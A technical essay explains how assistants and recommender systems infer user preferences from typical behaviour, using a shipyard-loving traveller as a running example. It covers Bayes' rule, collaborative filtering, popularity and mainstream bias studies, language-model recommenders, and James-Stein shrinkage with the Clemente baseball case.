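# Limits of inferring user goals from typical behaviour when preferences are atypical or new

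## How assistants and recommenders guess what a user wants

Recommenders are programs that choose which film, product or post a person sees next. Assistants, such as ChatGPT, answer requests in ordinary language and increasingly carry them out. Both have little information about the person they serve, so they fill the gaps with typical behaviour, meaning what most people, or most people with the same visible characteristics, do or choose in a given situation. A film service with no record of a new subscriber shows her the films that most subscribers watch. An assistant asked only for a cake recipe gives one that uses wheat flour.

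Inferring a user's goals from typical behaviour works for most people, which is why nearly every assistant and recommender does it. It is less reliable for people whose wishes are rare or too recent to have been recorded.

### A weekend in a port city

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to plan her weekend in a port city. Most visitors to the city want museums and restaurants, but she wants to see working shipyards. Her message gives only the city and the dates.

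That message is her request. Her goal is the outcome she wants from the itinerary, a weekend spent mostly around shipbuilding. The goal reflects a preference, which is a ranking of options that also applies to her other choices. For example, she would choose a shipyard over a museum in this city or another. Her behaviour is whatever an observer could record, such as her searches, her bookings and the places she visits.

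People's behaviour does not always reflect their preferences. A traveller might spend both days of a trip in museums because her sister had bought the tickets, and a recommender relying on a log of that trip would overestimate her interest in museums. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict that person's actions well and still fail to identify what they value.

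Her preference is atypical in that few people in the reference population, here the city's visitors, share it. She may be typical in every other way. Her request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open details she cares about. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes this from ambiguity, where a request has two or more readings that a careful reader can find in the words. An underspecified request is clear as written, and nothing in it signals that a detail is missing, so a model can assume a value for that detail and answer confidently.

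Such gaps are common. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, an assistant that searches for sources and writes a cited report. They identified 203 cases in which a researcher rephrased a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information missing from the first. In a third of those 176 cases, the first version had left out a preference, such as the criteria for a comparison. The sample of three people is small, however.

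### Bayes' rule for preferences

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a guess about someone should change with evidence. It starts from a prior, the probabilities that a system assigns to a user's possible preferences before it has any evidence from that user. Each piece of evidence then raises the preferences that would have made it likely and lowers the rest. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, put the inference of preferences from observed behaviour in these terms, and Evans and colleagues write the rule as

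P(θ given a) ∝ P(a given θ) × P(θ)

Here θ is a candidate preference, a is what the person did, and P(θ) is the prior. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one computes the right-hand side for every candidate, then scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose 90 percent of visitors to a city want museums and 10 percent want shipyards. If a user asks an assistant what to see there and gives no other information, the best guess is museums, which is right nine times in ten. Now suppose the user had asked the same assistant a week earlier how a dry dock works, and that 30 percent of shipyard visitors would ask such a question before the trip, compared with 2 percent of museum visitors. Multiplying each group's share of visitors by its chance of asking gives 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 for shipyards and 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018 for museums. Scaled to add up to 100 percent, these become 62.5 percent for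 shipyards and 37.5 percent for museums, so shipyards are now the better guess.

It would not have done so if her taste were rarer. If only 1 visitor in 100 wanted shipyards, the same clue would raise the probability that she did to about 13 percent, and museums would still be the better guess by a wide margin. The rarer a preference is, the more evidence its holder has to supply before it becomes the best guess.

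The calculation also needs P(a given θ), a theory of how preferences turn into actions. A common choice, which Evans and colleagues start from, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(α × expected utility), where utility measures how much the person values the result. The person chooses at random when α is zero and nearly always takes the best option when α is very large. A wrong theory spoils the inference however good the prior is, as it would with the sister's museum tickets.

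An assistant can infer what a user wants from what the user has said, as well as from behaviour. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) recounts an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should act. When comparing job offers for someone, the model may use priorities that the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them.

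Few deployed systems carry out this sum explicitly. Bayes' rule is better read as a yardstick for what recommenders and assistants approximate from data.

### Collaborative filtering

Recommenders get their evidence from other users. Collaborative filtering predicts one person's tastes from the recorded choices of people who chose similarly. Suppose a travel site holds these ratings, out of 5, for kinds of attraction:

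| | Art museum | Maritime museum | Fish restaurant | Container terminal | Shipyard tour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Carla | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Shipyard user | 1 | no rating | 3 | 5 | no rating |

The program first compares the shipyard user with each of the other users on the three items she has rated. Her ratings differ from Ana's by 3 points on average, from Ben's by about 2.7 and from Carla's by about 0.3. The program then turns each gap into a weight. With the simplest rule, 1 divided by the gap, Carla's ratings count nine times as much as Ana's and eight times as much as Ben's. For each attraction the shipyard user hasn't rated, the program takes the weighted average of the other three users' ratings. The shipyard tour scores 4.3 and the maritime museum 3.4, so the site recommends the shipyard tour. With a plain average, the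 scores would have been 2.7 and 4.3, and the site would have recommended the museum.

Practical systems usually measure similarity with a correlation or a related statistic, and many use clicks and purchases where ratings are scarce. They follow the same logic as this example and have the same weakness. The forecasts here depend on Carla. Without her row, the forecast for the shipyard tour drops to 1.5, while the forecast for the maritime museum rises to a perfect 5.

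Comparing people row by row becomes slow and unreliable when millions of users have each rated a handful of items. Matrix factorization, which became widely known after Simon Funk described his version in a 2006 blog post during the Netflix Prize contest, compresses the table. It gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, all the same length, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the shipyard user's list is (0.5, 2) and the shipyard tour's is (0.4, 2.2), the predicted rating is 0.2 + 4.4 = 4.6. The program adjusts all the lists until the predictions come close to the known ratings. Nobody decides in advance what the entries stand for, though an analyst may notice afterwards that the second entry tracks something like heavy industry. If each list has only one entry, the method amounts to recommending whatever is most popular,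 but if the lists are too long, it fits noise in the data. To limit this, designers penalize large entries, which in common versions keeps users with few ratings near the average, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

None of this helps if the woman has just opened her account, because the program has no ratings of hers to compare and no basis for her list of numbers. This is called the cold-start problem. It also affects new items, which no one has rated, and new services, which lack both users and ratings. As a stopgap, services usually show a new user the most popular items overall or in her region. Sites that have her age or country on record can use the tastes of people of the same age or from the same country. Some, like the film site MovieLens, ask new users to rate a few titles when they join. In Bayesian terms, popularity and demographic data supply a prior, and the requested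 ratings are evidence.

### How an assistant acquires its picture of most people

A language-model assistant has no table of users. Its picture of what people usually want comes out of training, in stages.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model adjusts its parameters to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. If most travel writing about port cities starts with museums, the model becomes likely to continue "a weekend in" with text that starts with museums. At this stage the model mostly just continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows one such model completing a sentence about the US president in 2006. It supplies the name, then continues into unrelated web text about plant breeders and the calendar. Further training on examples of questions with good answers teaches the model to reply.

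The next stage uses human comparisons, following a recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and that later work built on. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers and then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt in a set of about 33,000. They instructed the contractors to do their best to infer what the writer of the prompt had intended. Other people had written most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor's reading of a prompt could differ from what the user intended.

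From these rankings the developers train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

A and B are two responses to the same prompt, and P is the probability that a judge picks A. The reward model gives the responses scores r(A) and r(B), and exp is the exponential function, 2.718… raised to the power in the brackets. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 for A gives 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. The formula is the earlier rule about actions and utility, with two options and α set to 1.

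Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. If nine judges in ten, reading the bare request for a weekend itinerary, prefer the museum version to the shipyard version, the best-fitting scores put the museum version ahead by about 2.2. In the last step, the assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The museum itinerary is therefore likely to become the default output, the one the system produces when the user gives only the bare request. A single score for everyone adequately summarises what most judges like, though it has other drawbacks.

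Lambert describes human feedback as now one part of a longer training process that also includes tasks with checkable answers. The comparisons may also come from experts, automatic checkers or other AI models, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). The paper treats the Bradley-Terry formula as a deliberately minimal approximation, useful because it makes the training objective simple. When another AI model supplies the comparisons, the assistant learns about typical taste from that model's judgements rather than directly from people.

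### Why guess at all

Most details of an itinerary, such as whether lunch is at half past twelve or one o'clock, matter little to most travellers. Someone who had to settle every such point in advance might save little effort by having an assistant plan the trip. Accordingly, in *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI expects models to fill in details on their own when they carry out tasks, while keeping side effects under control.

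In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, one of them travel advice, and omitted some from each prompt. In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98 percent of the time. The share was 70.7 percent for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather. Yang and colleagues suggest that models already learn format rules in training because those rules are more universal. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because performance fell by as much as 19 percent as the list grew. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better, but users would still have to write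 the lists.

An assistant can also infer too much. The October 2026 *Model Spec*, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns equally against purely literal obedience and against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An assistant that avoids the first fault by guessing typical wishes can commit the second unnoticed, because the result looks like good service. When Wen and colleagues removed or blurred details in research questions, the agents' answers met the original need markedly less well, but their citations remained about as sound. The shipyard user could likewise receive an itinerary with accurate opening hours and sensible walking distances but no shipyard.

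## What makes a preference atypical, and how recommenders treat it

The shipyard user has one rare wish and may be typical in every other way. People also call two other kinds of user "atypical", and guesses from typical behaviour go wrong in a different way for each kind.

An atypical person differs from the majority on most things. For example, a visitor might sleep by day, eat out of tins and come to photograph storm drains. Typical behaviour is a poor guide to nearly everything this visitor wants, but such people are few. An ordinary person with an atypical preference, like the shipyard user, gets good guesses about almost everything except what brought her to the city. Other people have an unusual combination of common preferences. Very few visitors want museums, a vegetarian lunch, an early start and no stairs all at once, though many want each one.

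Most people have an unusual combination of tastes. Suppose an itinerary covers 20 details, such as the hour of lunch and the length of the walks, and 90 percent of visitors share the majority taste on each. If tastes on different details are independent, about 12 percent of visitors (0.9^20) share the majority taste on all 20. Another 27 percent would change one detail of the majority's itinerary, and 61 percent would change two or more. None of these changes need be strange, since one visitor in ten wants each of them. If visitors were instead split evenly between two options on every detail, any particular combination of 20 tastes would belong to about one person in a million.

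Real tastes are rarely independent. Someone who skips the art museum will probably skip the sculpture garden too. In the extreme case, the same 10 percent of visitors disagree with the majority on every detail, and the majority's itinerary suits the other 90 percent completely. How strongly tastes correlate therefore determines whether a system that follows the majority makes large errors for a few people or small errors for nearly everyone.

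### How unpopular tastes spread across people

The same question arises for online shops, which don't have to fit their stock on shelves. Their catalogues have a "long tail" of many items that each sell little but together make up a sizeable share of sales. A minority of customers might buy nearly all of these items, or almost everyone might buy a few. Goel, Broder and colleagues (2010) tested both possibilities in *Anatomy of the Long Tail*, using five large datasets, including nearly 100 million film ratings by some 430,000 Netflix users, over 700 million song ratings by about two million users of Yahoo's music service, and a month of Yahoo searches.

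They ranked the items by popularity and imagined a shop that stocked only the highest-ranked ones. They call a user "p-percent satisfied" if the shop stocks at least p percent of the items she has rated, searched for or viewed. For films they set the stock at 3,000 titles, about what a large DVD shop carried at the time. Those films accounted for 87 percent of all ratings, but only 11 percent of Netflix users had rated only films in that stock. In music, with a stock of 50,000 songs, the figure was 5 percent.

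People may try obscure things and dislike them, so Goel and colleagues repeated the count using only films that a user had given at least four stars out of five. About 85 percent of users had rated at least one film outside the 3,000 that highly. For 32 percent of users, such films made up at least a tenth of their highly rated films.

Goel and colleagues modelled what film ratings would look like if everyone were equally eccentric. Each simulated user rates a realistic number of different films, picked at random in proportion to their popularity. The average Netflix user in the data had rated about 230 films, about 30 of which would fall outside the 3,000 under this model. To be 90 percent satisfied, she could have no more than 23 outside, which would happen only about one time in ten. Over all users, the model predicted that 14 percent would be at least 90 percent satisfied, but the actual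 figure was 63 percent.

Most people rate fewer obscure films than they would if they chose at random. Obscure films still collect 13 percent of all ratings, so the remaining users, who lean away from the mainstream, must rate many more. The hat model makes the same independence assumption as the itinerary example, and it fails because someone who makes one unpopular choice is more likely to make others.

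A recommender can therefore learn something from how far down the popularity ranking a person's past choices lie. Goel and colleagues call the median rank of a person's items her eccentricity. On Netflix, the middle half of users had an eccentricity between 226 and 683. Even someone at the upper end of that range had given half of her ratings to the roughly 700 most popular films. The typical user with unpopular tastes also has plenty of popular ones, so she is easy to mistake for a mainstream user.

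### Popularity bias and mainstream bias

A system with popularity bias recommends popular items more often than a user's taste warrants. A system with mainstream bias gives less accurate recommendations to people with unusual tastes. The two biases often occur together, but Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2021) point out in *Leave No User Behind* that measuring how often popular items appear does not show how well a system serves different groups of people.

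Suppose a travel site detects that the shipyard user likes little-known attractions and offers her a chapel, a button museum and a disused tram depot. The list has no popularity bias but is useless to her. The reverse can happen to a visitor who goes to all the famous sights and dislikes most of them. Her history contains only popular items, yet a program that predicts her ratings from other people's will get them wrong.

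Both biases start in the data. Popular items get more ratings and clicks, so collaborative filtering has more data to support recommending them. Unusual users have few close matches, as in the previous section's travel-site example, where the shipyard user had only Carla. Mainstream users also supply most of the ratings that a matrix-factorization program learns from, so the program fits its lists of numbers mainly to those users.

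### Popular films for people who prefer obscure ones

Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, asked which users receive the surplus of popular items. They used about a million ratings of some 3,900 films by 6,040 MovieLens users and counted the top 20 percent of films by popularity as popular. They sorted the users by the share of popular films in their histories. The bottom fifth were niche users, whose histories were more than half unpopular films. The top fifth were "blockbuster-focused" users, whose histories averaged more than 85 percent popular films. The rest were "diverse".

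The researchers compared four methods that learn from ratings: two nearest-neighbour methods, one matching similar users and the other similar items, and two versions of matrix factorization. For reference, they added a list of the most popular films and a random list. Each method recommended ten films per user. The four learning methods were tuned to about the same precision (the share of recommended films that turned out to be relevant), so differences in precision didn't distort the comparison between them.

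Their main measure is the change in group average popularity:

ΔGAP(g) = (GAPr(g) − GAPp(g)) / GAPp(g)

Here g is a group of users, and a film's popularity is the share of all users who have rated it. GAPp is the average popularity of the films in each member's history, averaged over the members. GAPr is the same calculation for the films the system recommends to them. A ΔGAP of zero means that the recommendations are on average as popular as the films the group has rated. If niche users' films have an average popularity of 10 percent and their recommendations 30 percent, ΔGAP is 2. For blockbuster-focused users with averages of 25 and 35 percent, ΔGAP is 0.4.

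Niche users had the highest ΔGAP under every method, partly because the formula divides by the group's starting level. A rise of ten percentage points counts as 1 for a group that starts at 10 percent and as 0.4 for one that starts at 25. Abdollahpouri and colleagues also directly compared the share of popular films in people's histories with the share in their recommendations, and that gap was also widest for niche users. SVD++, a matrix-factorization method, came closest to matching the mix in people's histories.

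*User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), by some of the same researchers, revisits the question with a narrower definition of a hit. In the MovieLens data, 111 films, less than 3 percent of the catalogue, received over 20 percent of all ratings. The item-matching method recommended only these films, even to users who mostly watched others.

They also tested a remedy in which an ordinary recommender proposes 100 films and a second program picks ten of them, balancing predicted liking against how closely the mix of popular, middling and obscure films matches the user's history. They measured the mismatch with a statistical distance that is zero when the two mixes are identical. On MovieLens the average mismatch fell from 0.37 to 0.15, and on a set of music records from 0.47 to 0.25. Precision also fell, from 32.7 to 28.9 percent for films, or about 0.4 fewer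 hits per list of ten, and from 7.6 to 7.1 percent for music.

### Exposure, taste and satisfaction

All of these studies rely on logs, which reflect what a service showed people as well as what they like. Netflix subscribers may have joined because ordinary shops bored them, and Netflix's recommender may have steered them to obscure films whose absence they would never have noticed. Goel and colleagues raise both possibilities, but reply that web searches, where people type what they want with little steering, show the same pattern. A search engine that answered only the most common queries, up to 95 percent of the total, would still leave one user in five with more than a tenth of their queries unanswered. This is good evidence that unpopular tastes are widespread, but it gives less support to the exact percentages for films and music.

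What a recommender shows can also hide unusual tastes. It shows popular items, users respond to those, and their responses train its next version. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, describe this as a vicious circle of growing popularity bias. If a travel site has never shown the shipyard user a shipyard, her history makes her look more mainstream than she is, and a recommender that matches her history perfectly will still miss what she wants.

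Some users may also appear niche simply because they watch many films. Niche users on MovieLens had rated the most films, and anyone who rates enough films runs out of popular ones. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Goel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.2 between the number of films a Netflix user had rated and that user's eccentricity.

Another objection is that a niche user may enjoy a popular film. Lichtenberg and colleagues accept this, and hold that a system may recommend popular items more often where they are more relevant to the user. Average ratings on Netflix rose with a film's popularity, which supports this view. So does the re-ranking program's loss of precision, because some of the popular films it removed were ones people would have chosen.

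In the Yahoo music data, however, the most obscure songs had slightly higher average ratings than the most popular ones. A recommendation can also please a user without helping her. The shipyard user might well enjoy the city's famous maritime museum, but she would have found it on her own, and a list can still leave out the one place she came for even if she likes everything on it.

A mismatch in popularity is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a service has failed anyone. Studies of mainstream bias provide better evidence by measuring how accurately a system predicts each person's own ratings.

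### Giving unusual users more weight in training

Li and colleagues worked with a system that compresses a person's reviews into a short list of numbers and predicts ratings from that list. Compression tends to preserve what many users share and lose what is peculiar to one. The researchers therefore also had the system reconstruct each person's reviews from the list, which it does badly if it has discarded that person's peculiarities.

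They tested the change on Amazon video, Amazon music and beer reviews, and sorted users by how large the original system's errors had been for them. The table gives the average change in prediction error, in stars on a five-star scale.

| Users, by how well the original system served them | Video | Music | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-served tenth | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
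| Next 40 percent | 0.026 better | 0.018 better | 0.012 better |
| Next 40 percent | 0.027 better | 0.011 better | 0.006 better |
| Worst-served tenth | 0.031 worse | 0.017 worse | 0.012 worse |

The gains are small compared with the typical error of about 0.7 to 1 star, and results got worse for the people who had the most to gain. Li and colleagues call this collateral damage to a minority who are hard to satisfy anyway, which is at odds with their paper's title, *Leave No User Behind*.

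Using reviews at all brought a much larger improvement. Compared with matrix factorization on ratings alone, the original review-based system cut the error by roughly 0.12 stars for video, 0.10 for music and 0.33 for beer, averaged across the four groups and weighted by their share of users. The users for whom matrix factorization had done worst gained the most. More evidence about each person seems to have helped unusual users far more than the second task did.

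A more direct approach is to change the training objective. Recommenders normally learn by reducing the average error over all users, so the majority influences the model more than a minority does. *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (Li, 2023) instead uses cost-sensitive training, which multiplies each user's error by a weight and gives the largest weights to the least mainstream users.

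Suppose a site has 90 users who like museums and 10 who like shipyards. An adjustment to its recommender would reduce the error by 1 point for each museum lover and increase it by 5 for each shipyard lover. Ordinary training makes the adjustment because the 90-point reduction is larger than the 50-point increase. If each shipyard lover has a weight of 3, the increase counts as 150 points, so training rejects the adjustment.

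To set the weights, the designer has to decide who is mainstream. Li compared several measures and concluded that the accuracy of a user's current recommendations may be the most direct and powerful one. The program then gives the most weight to the users whose recommendations are least accurate, so the designer doesn't have to define unusual taste. But some users are hard to predict because they rate carelessly or share an account with their children, rather than because their tastes are rare, and giving them extra weight pushes the program to fit noise.

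Weights also can't supply missing information. They make the program give more priority to reproducing the shipyard user's existing ratings, but its forecast for the shipyard tour still depends on someone like Carla.

### Language models as recommenders

Language models now recommend films, books and itineraries, both as assistants and inside companies' recommenders. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) describes two ways these systems can acquire popularity bias. Models trained further on recommendation data may absorb its popularity patterns. Models used without that training still rely on what they learned in pretraining, from text in which famous things appear more often.

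Lichtenberg and colleagues gave unchanged models a MovieLens user's viewing history and asked for ten films. To compare popularity, they took the logarithm of the number of ratings each film had received, then subtracted the average for the user's own films from the average for the recommended ones. The logarithm keeps a few very popular films from dominating the result, as they can in measures like ΔGAP, which the researchers consider a serious flaw. A score of zero means the two averages are equal, and a score of 0.7 means the recommended films typically have about twice as many ratings as the user's own. The hit rate measures how often the list contained films the researchers had held back from the user's record.

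| Recommender | Popularity difference | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular films | 1.46 | 0.014 |
| Collaborative filtering, similar items | 0.96 | 0.282 |
| Collaborative filtering, similar users | 0.63 | 0.411 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.067 |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.081 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 | 0.054 |
| GPT-4, told to match the user's usual level of popularity | 0.34 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4, told to recommend niche films | −0.97 | 0.005 |

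Two of the three language models had less popularity bias than either form of collaborative filtering, but they were far less accurate. The best of them had about a fifth of the hit rate of the similar-users method. Lichtenberg and colleagues attribute the gap to collaborative filtering having access to every user's history, while the language models were given only one user's. Bluntly requesting niche films produced suggestions much more obscure than the films in the user's own history, and almost no hits. Some of those suggestions may have been good but could not count as hits because they were missing from the MovieLens catalogue.

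Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, got similar results for popularity and better ones for accuracy. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on books, music and films. GPT-4's recommended films had 96 ratings each on average, compared with 126 for the similar-users method, 182 for a list of the most popular films and 22 for random picks. On books, GPT-4 was nearly twice as accurate as the best conventional method, which compares authors and genres, but the books it recommended had 40 ratings each on average, compared with 7 for that method. These averages don't show whether the users would have wanted something more obscure.

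Among new users with no more than ten recorded items, GPT-4 was more accurate than the conventional methods on films, but its choices were more popular than those of the best conventional method, at 103 ratings against 65. In music, GPT-4's choices were less popular, at 70 against 108. Di Palma and colleagues warn that GPT-4 has memorised much of a related MovieLens data set, so some of its accuracy may come from recall. Both teams used models from 2022 and 2023, and current models are much more capable.

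Language models seem to be better at identifying similar items than at identifying people with similar tastes. Hu (2025), in *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation*, tested dozens of models on questions built from film and shopping records. The best models picked the item most similar to a given one, judged by who had chosen both, 55 percent of the time. When they had to pick the user most similar to a given user, the figure was 29 percent. The travel site chose the shipyard tour by finding a similar user.

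Reports on popularity bias in large language models conflict partly because developers use the models differently. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, concludes that models used without further training often show weaker popularity bias than traditional recommenders, while several studies find that further training on recommendation data makes the bias worse. A company that trains a model on its own logs to improve accuracy may therefore lose some of this advantage.

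Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs*, found that the bias persists in unchanged models too, and that asking for variety does little to reduce it. When they requested a "diverse" list of films, the models mostly swapped one set of popular films for another from different genres. Telling the model whether the user leaned towards popular or niche films worked better. With Alibaba's Qwen-max, this raised the share of all niche films that appeared in at least one user's list from 1.3 to 6.2 percent. A ranking score, which is 1 when the first relevant film is at the top of the list and one half when it comes second, rose from 0.08 to 0.45.

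A plain instruction to avoid recommending only popular films had already raised the ranking score to 0.40, so most of that second gain did not depend on describing the user. The film results also provide almost no evidence about niche users. Luo and colleagues set the boundary at half of a person's viewing, and by that definition only 9 of the 138,493 MovieLens users were niche.

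## Why leaning on the average helps overall and fails exceptional users

A travel site that has recorded one search for dry docks can't tell whether the user has a lasting interest in them. Shrinkage, which common versions of matrix factorization use, pulls estimates based on so little data towards the group average. This lowers the total error over a group of users but raises the error for some of them, and a short derivation shows which ones.

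### Shrinkage for one user

Suppose the site has to estimate how many hours of a weekend each visitor would like to spend at working docks and shipyards. Let t be a visitor's true answer. Across all visitors, t has mean m and variance v (the average squared distance from the mean). The site can't observe t directly, so it uses the visitor's clicks and searches to calculate a reading y, which equals t plus random noise with mean zero and variance s.

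If the site uses y as it stands, its expected squared error is s for every visitor. Alternatively, it can guess

m + c(y − m)

where c is a number between 0 and 1. With c = 1 the guess is the raw reading, and with c = 0 every visitor gets the average. For a visitor whose true preference is t, the expected squared error of this guess is

c²s + (1 − c)²(t − m)²

The first term is the noise that still gets through. The second is the cost of pulling the visitor towards the average, and it grows with the square of her distance from it. Averaged over all visitors, (t − m)² equals v, so the average error is c²s + (1 − c)²v. This is smallest when

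c = v/(v + s)

The average squared error is then c × s, which is always less than s. If the noise varies as much as the visitors' tastes do (v = s), c is one half, so shrinkage halves the average squared error. When both tastes and noise follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), Bayes' rule with the population as the prior gives the same guess.

Suppose the average visitor wants 2 hours at the docks, and v and s both equal 1. For a visitor who wants exactly 2 hours, shrinkage cuts the expected squared error from 1 to 0.25. The shipyard user wants 8 hours, but the site's guess for her will average 5, so her expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 0.25 × 36 = 9.25.

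Setting the shrunk error equal to s gives the break-even point. Shrinkage does worse than the raw reading once

(t − m)² > 2v + s

In the example, the right-hand side is 3, so the break-even distance is about 1.7 hours. Visitors who want between roughly 0.3 and 3.7 hours gain from shrinkage, and the rest lose. If tastes are normally distributed, about 8 percent of visitors lose. No one can gain more than 0.75 on this scale, but there is no upper limit on how much a visitor can lose.

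More evidence about the same person weakens the pull towards the population average. The average of n independent readings has a noise variance of s/n, so c becomes v/(v + s/n), which rises towards 1 as n grows. When v = s, c equals n/(n + 1). The site's typical guess for the shipyard user rises from 5 hours after one reading to 6.5 after three and 7.4 after nine, and its expected squared error falls from 9.25 to 0.45. The break-even distance also shrinks, so the share of visitors who would do better with their raw average rises, to a maximum of about 16 percent. By then the two estimates differ too little to matter much.

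This only works if the readings reflect her own preference, and not just what the site chose to show her.

### Eighteen baseball players

A real site wouldn't know m or v in advance. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein showed that one can estimate both from the readings themselves and still come out ahead. With N readings, the estimate of m is their plain average, and the estimate of c is

1 − (N − 3)s / (sum of squared distances of the readings from their average)

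Their theorem covers four or more quantities, each measured with normal noise of the same known variance. The shrunk estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the raw readings, whatever the true values are and even if the quantities are unrelated. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, calls this the most striking result of statistical theory since the Second World War. However, the theorem guarantees a lower expected error only for the total, not for any one individual.

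The standard illustration comes from baseball. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) predicted the batting averages (hits divided by attempts) of 18 players for the rest of the 1970 season, after each had batted 45 times. They included Roberto Clemente, whom they knew to be an exceptional hitter, because they expected the method to do poorly on an extreme case.

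The 18 early averages had a mean of .265, and the formula gave a factor c of .212. A factor that low means most of the spread was luck. Clemente had hit .400, so his shrunk estimate was .265 + .212 × (.400 − .265) = .294. Thurman Munson, another star, had started badly at .178, and his estimate rose to .247. Across all 18 players, shrinkage reduced the total squared error from .077 to .022.

Clemente hit .346 over the rest of the season. The raw figure was .054 too high and the shrunk figure was .052 too low, so shrinking barely improved his estimate, though it greatly improved the estimates for the group as a whole. In Efron and Morris's version, which first transforms the averages to even out their noise, his estimate is .290, very slightly worse than the raw figure. The break-even formula predicts a near tie, because with these values of c and s the break-even distance is about .082, and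 Clemente's later average was .081 above the mean.

A single season's results could reflect luck, so the textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* repeats the exercise with 1,000 simulated seasons of 90 attempts each, treating each player's later average as his true ability. Shrinkage again gave a much lower total error, but it gave a higher error for four of the 18 players, the two best and the two worst. Clemente's typical error was .077 with shrinkage and .049 without, and his shrunk estimate was too low in all 1,000 runs. Doubling the number of attempts leaves less noise for shrinkage to remove, so it stops helping at a shorter distance from the average, and Clemente is beyond that distance.

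Efron calls this the Clemente problem. A player's own record is direct evidence about him, and the records of the other 17 are indirect evidence. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) quotes Efron's question of how to protect atypical cases from too much indirect evidence. A wrong forecast of a batting average does little harm, but in *Rejoinder* (2010), a reply to commentators, Efron imagines the same numbers as cure rates for 18 experimental drugs against a terrible disease. Lowering the best drug's estimated cure rate from .400 to .294 would then look much less attractive.

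One remedy is to choose a better group. A baseball fan would have known that Clemente had been among the best hitters for years and would not have pooled him with 17 ordinary players. Likewise, if the travel site knew that the shipyard user was a naval engineer, it could pull her towards the average naval engineer, who may want 6 hours at the docks. But the site would need to know her profession, and a smaller group has a less reliable average. There is also no settled rule for picking the group. Efron gives the example of brain scans from twelve children, six of them dyslexic. Testing only the front half of the brain flagged 281 locations where the dyslexic children seemed to differ from the others, while testing the whole brain flagged only 198. Efron asks for a theory of how relevant group data are to an individual estimate.

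### Protecting unusual users from the average

Efron and Morris's own remedy is a limited translation rule, which shrinks estimates as usual but never moves one more than a fixed distance from the raw reading. The cap only affects people far from the average, so people near it still get the full benefit of shrinkage. In the stricter of the two versions they tried on the baseball data, the cap was about 0.7 standard deviations of the noise. Ordinary shrinkage had moved Clemente by more than twice that.

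The cap greatly reduces the largest expected error for any one player. If the raw reading has an expected squared error of 1, ordinary shrinkage can raise a player's error to as much as 4.60. The stricter cap limits it to 1.52 and keeps 80 percent of the reduction in error that shrinkage brings to the group.

Pericchi and Perez change the prior instead. Ordinary shrinkage assumes that true values follow a normal distribution, which makes extreme values very rare. In the travel example, a visitor who wanted 8 hours at the docks would be about one in a billion. If the site gets a reading of 8, the most likely explanation under this assumption is that the visitor wants 5 hours and the reading is 3 hours too high. A heavy-tailed prior gives extreme values a higher, more realistic probability. Pericchi and Perez try two, the double exponential and the Cauchy, which has even heavier tails. They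 set the widths so that the middle half of the population covers the same range as under the normal prior.

Applied to the travel example, with m = 2 and v = s = 1, the three priors give these guesses:

| Reading | Normal prior | Double exponential prior | Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 8 hours | 5.0 | 7.0 | 7.6 |

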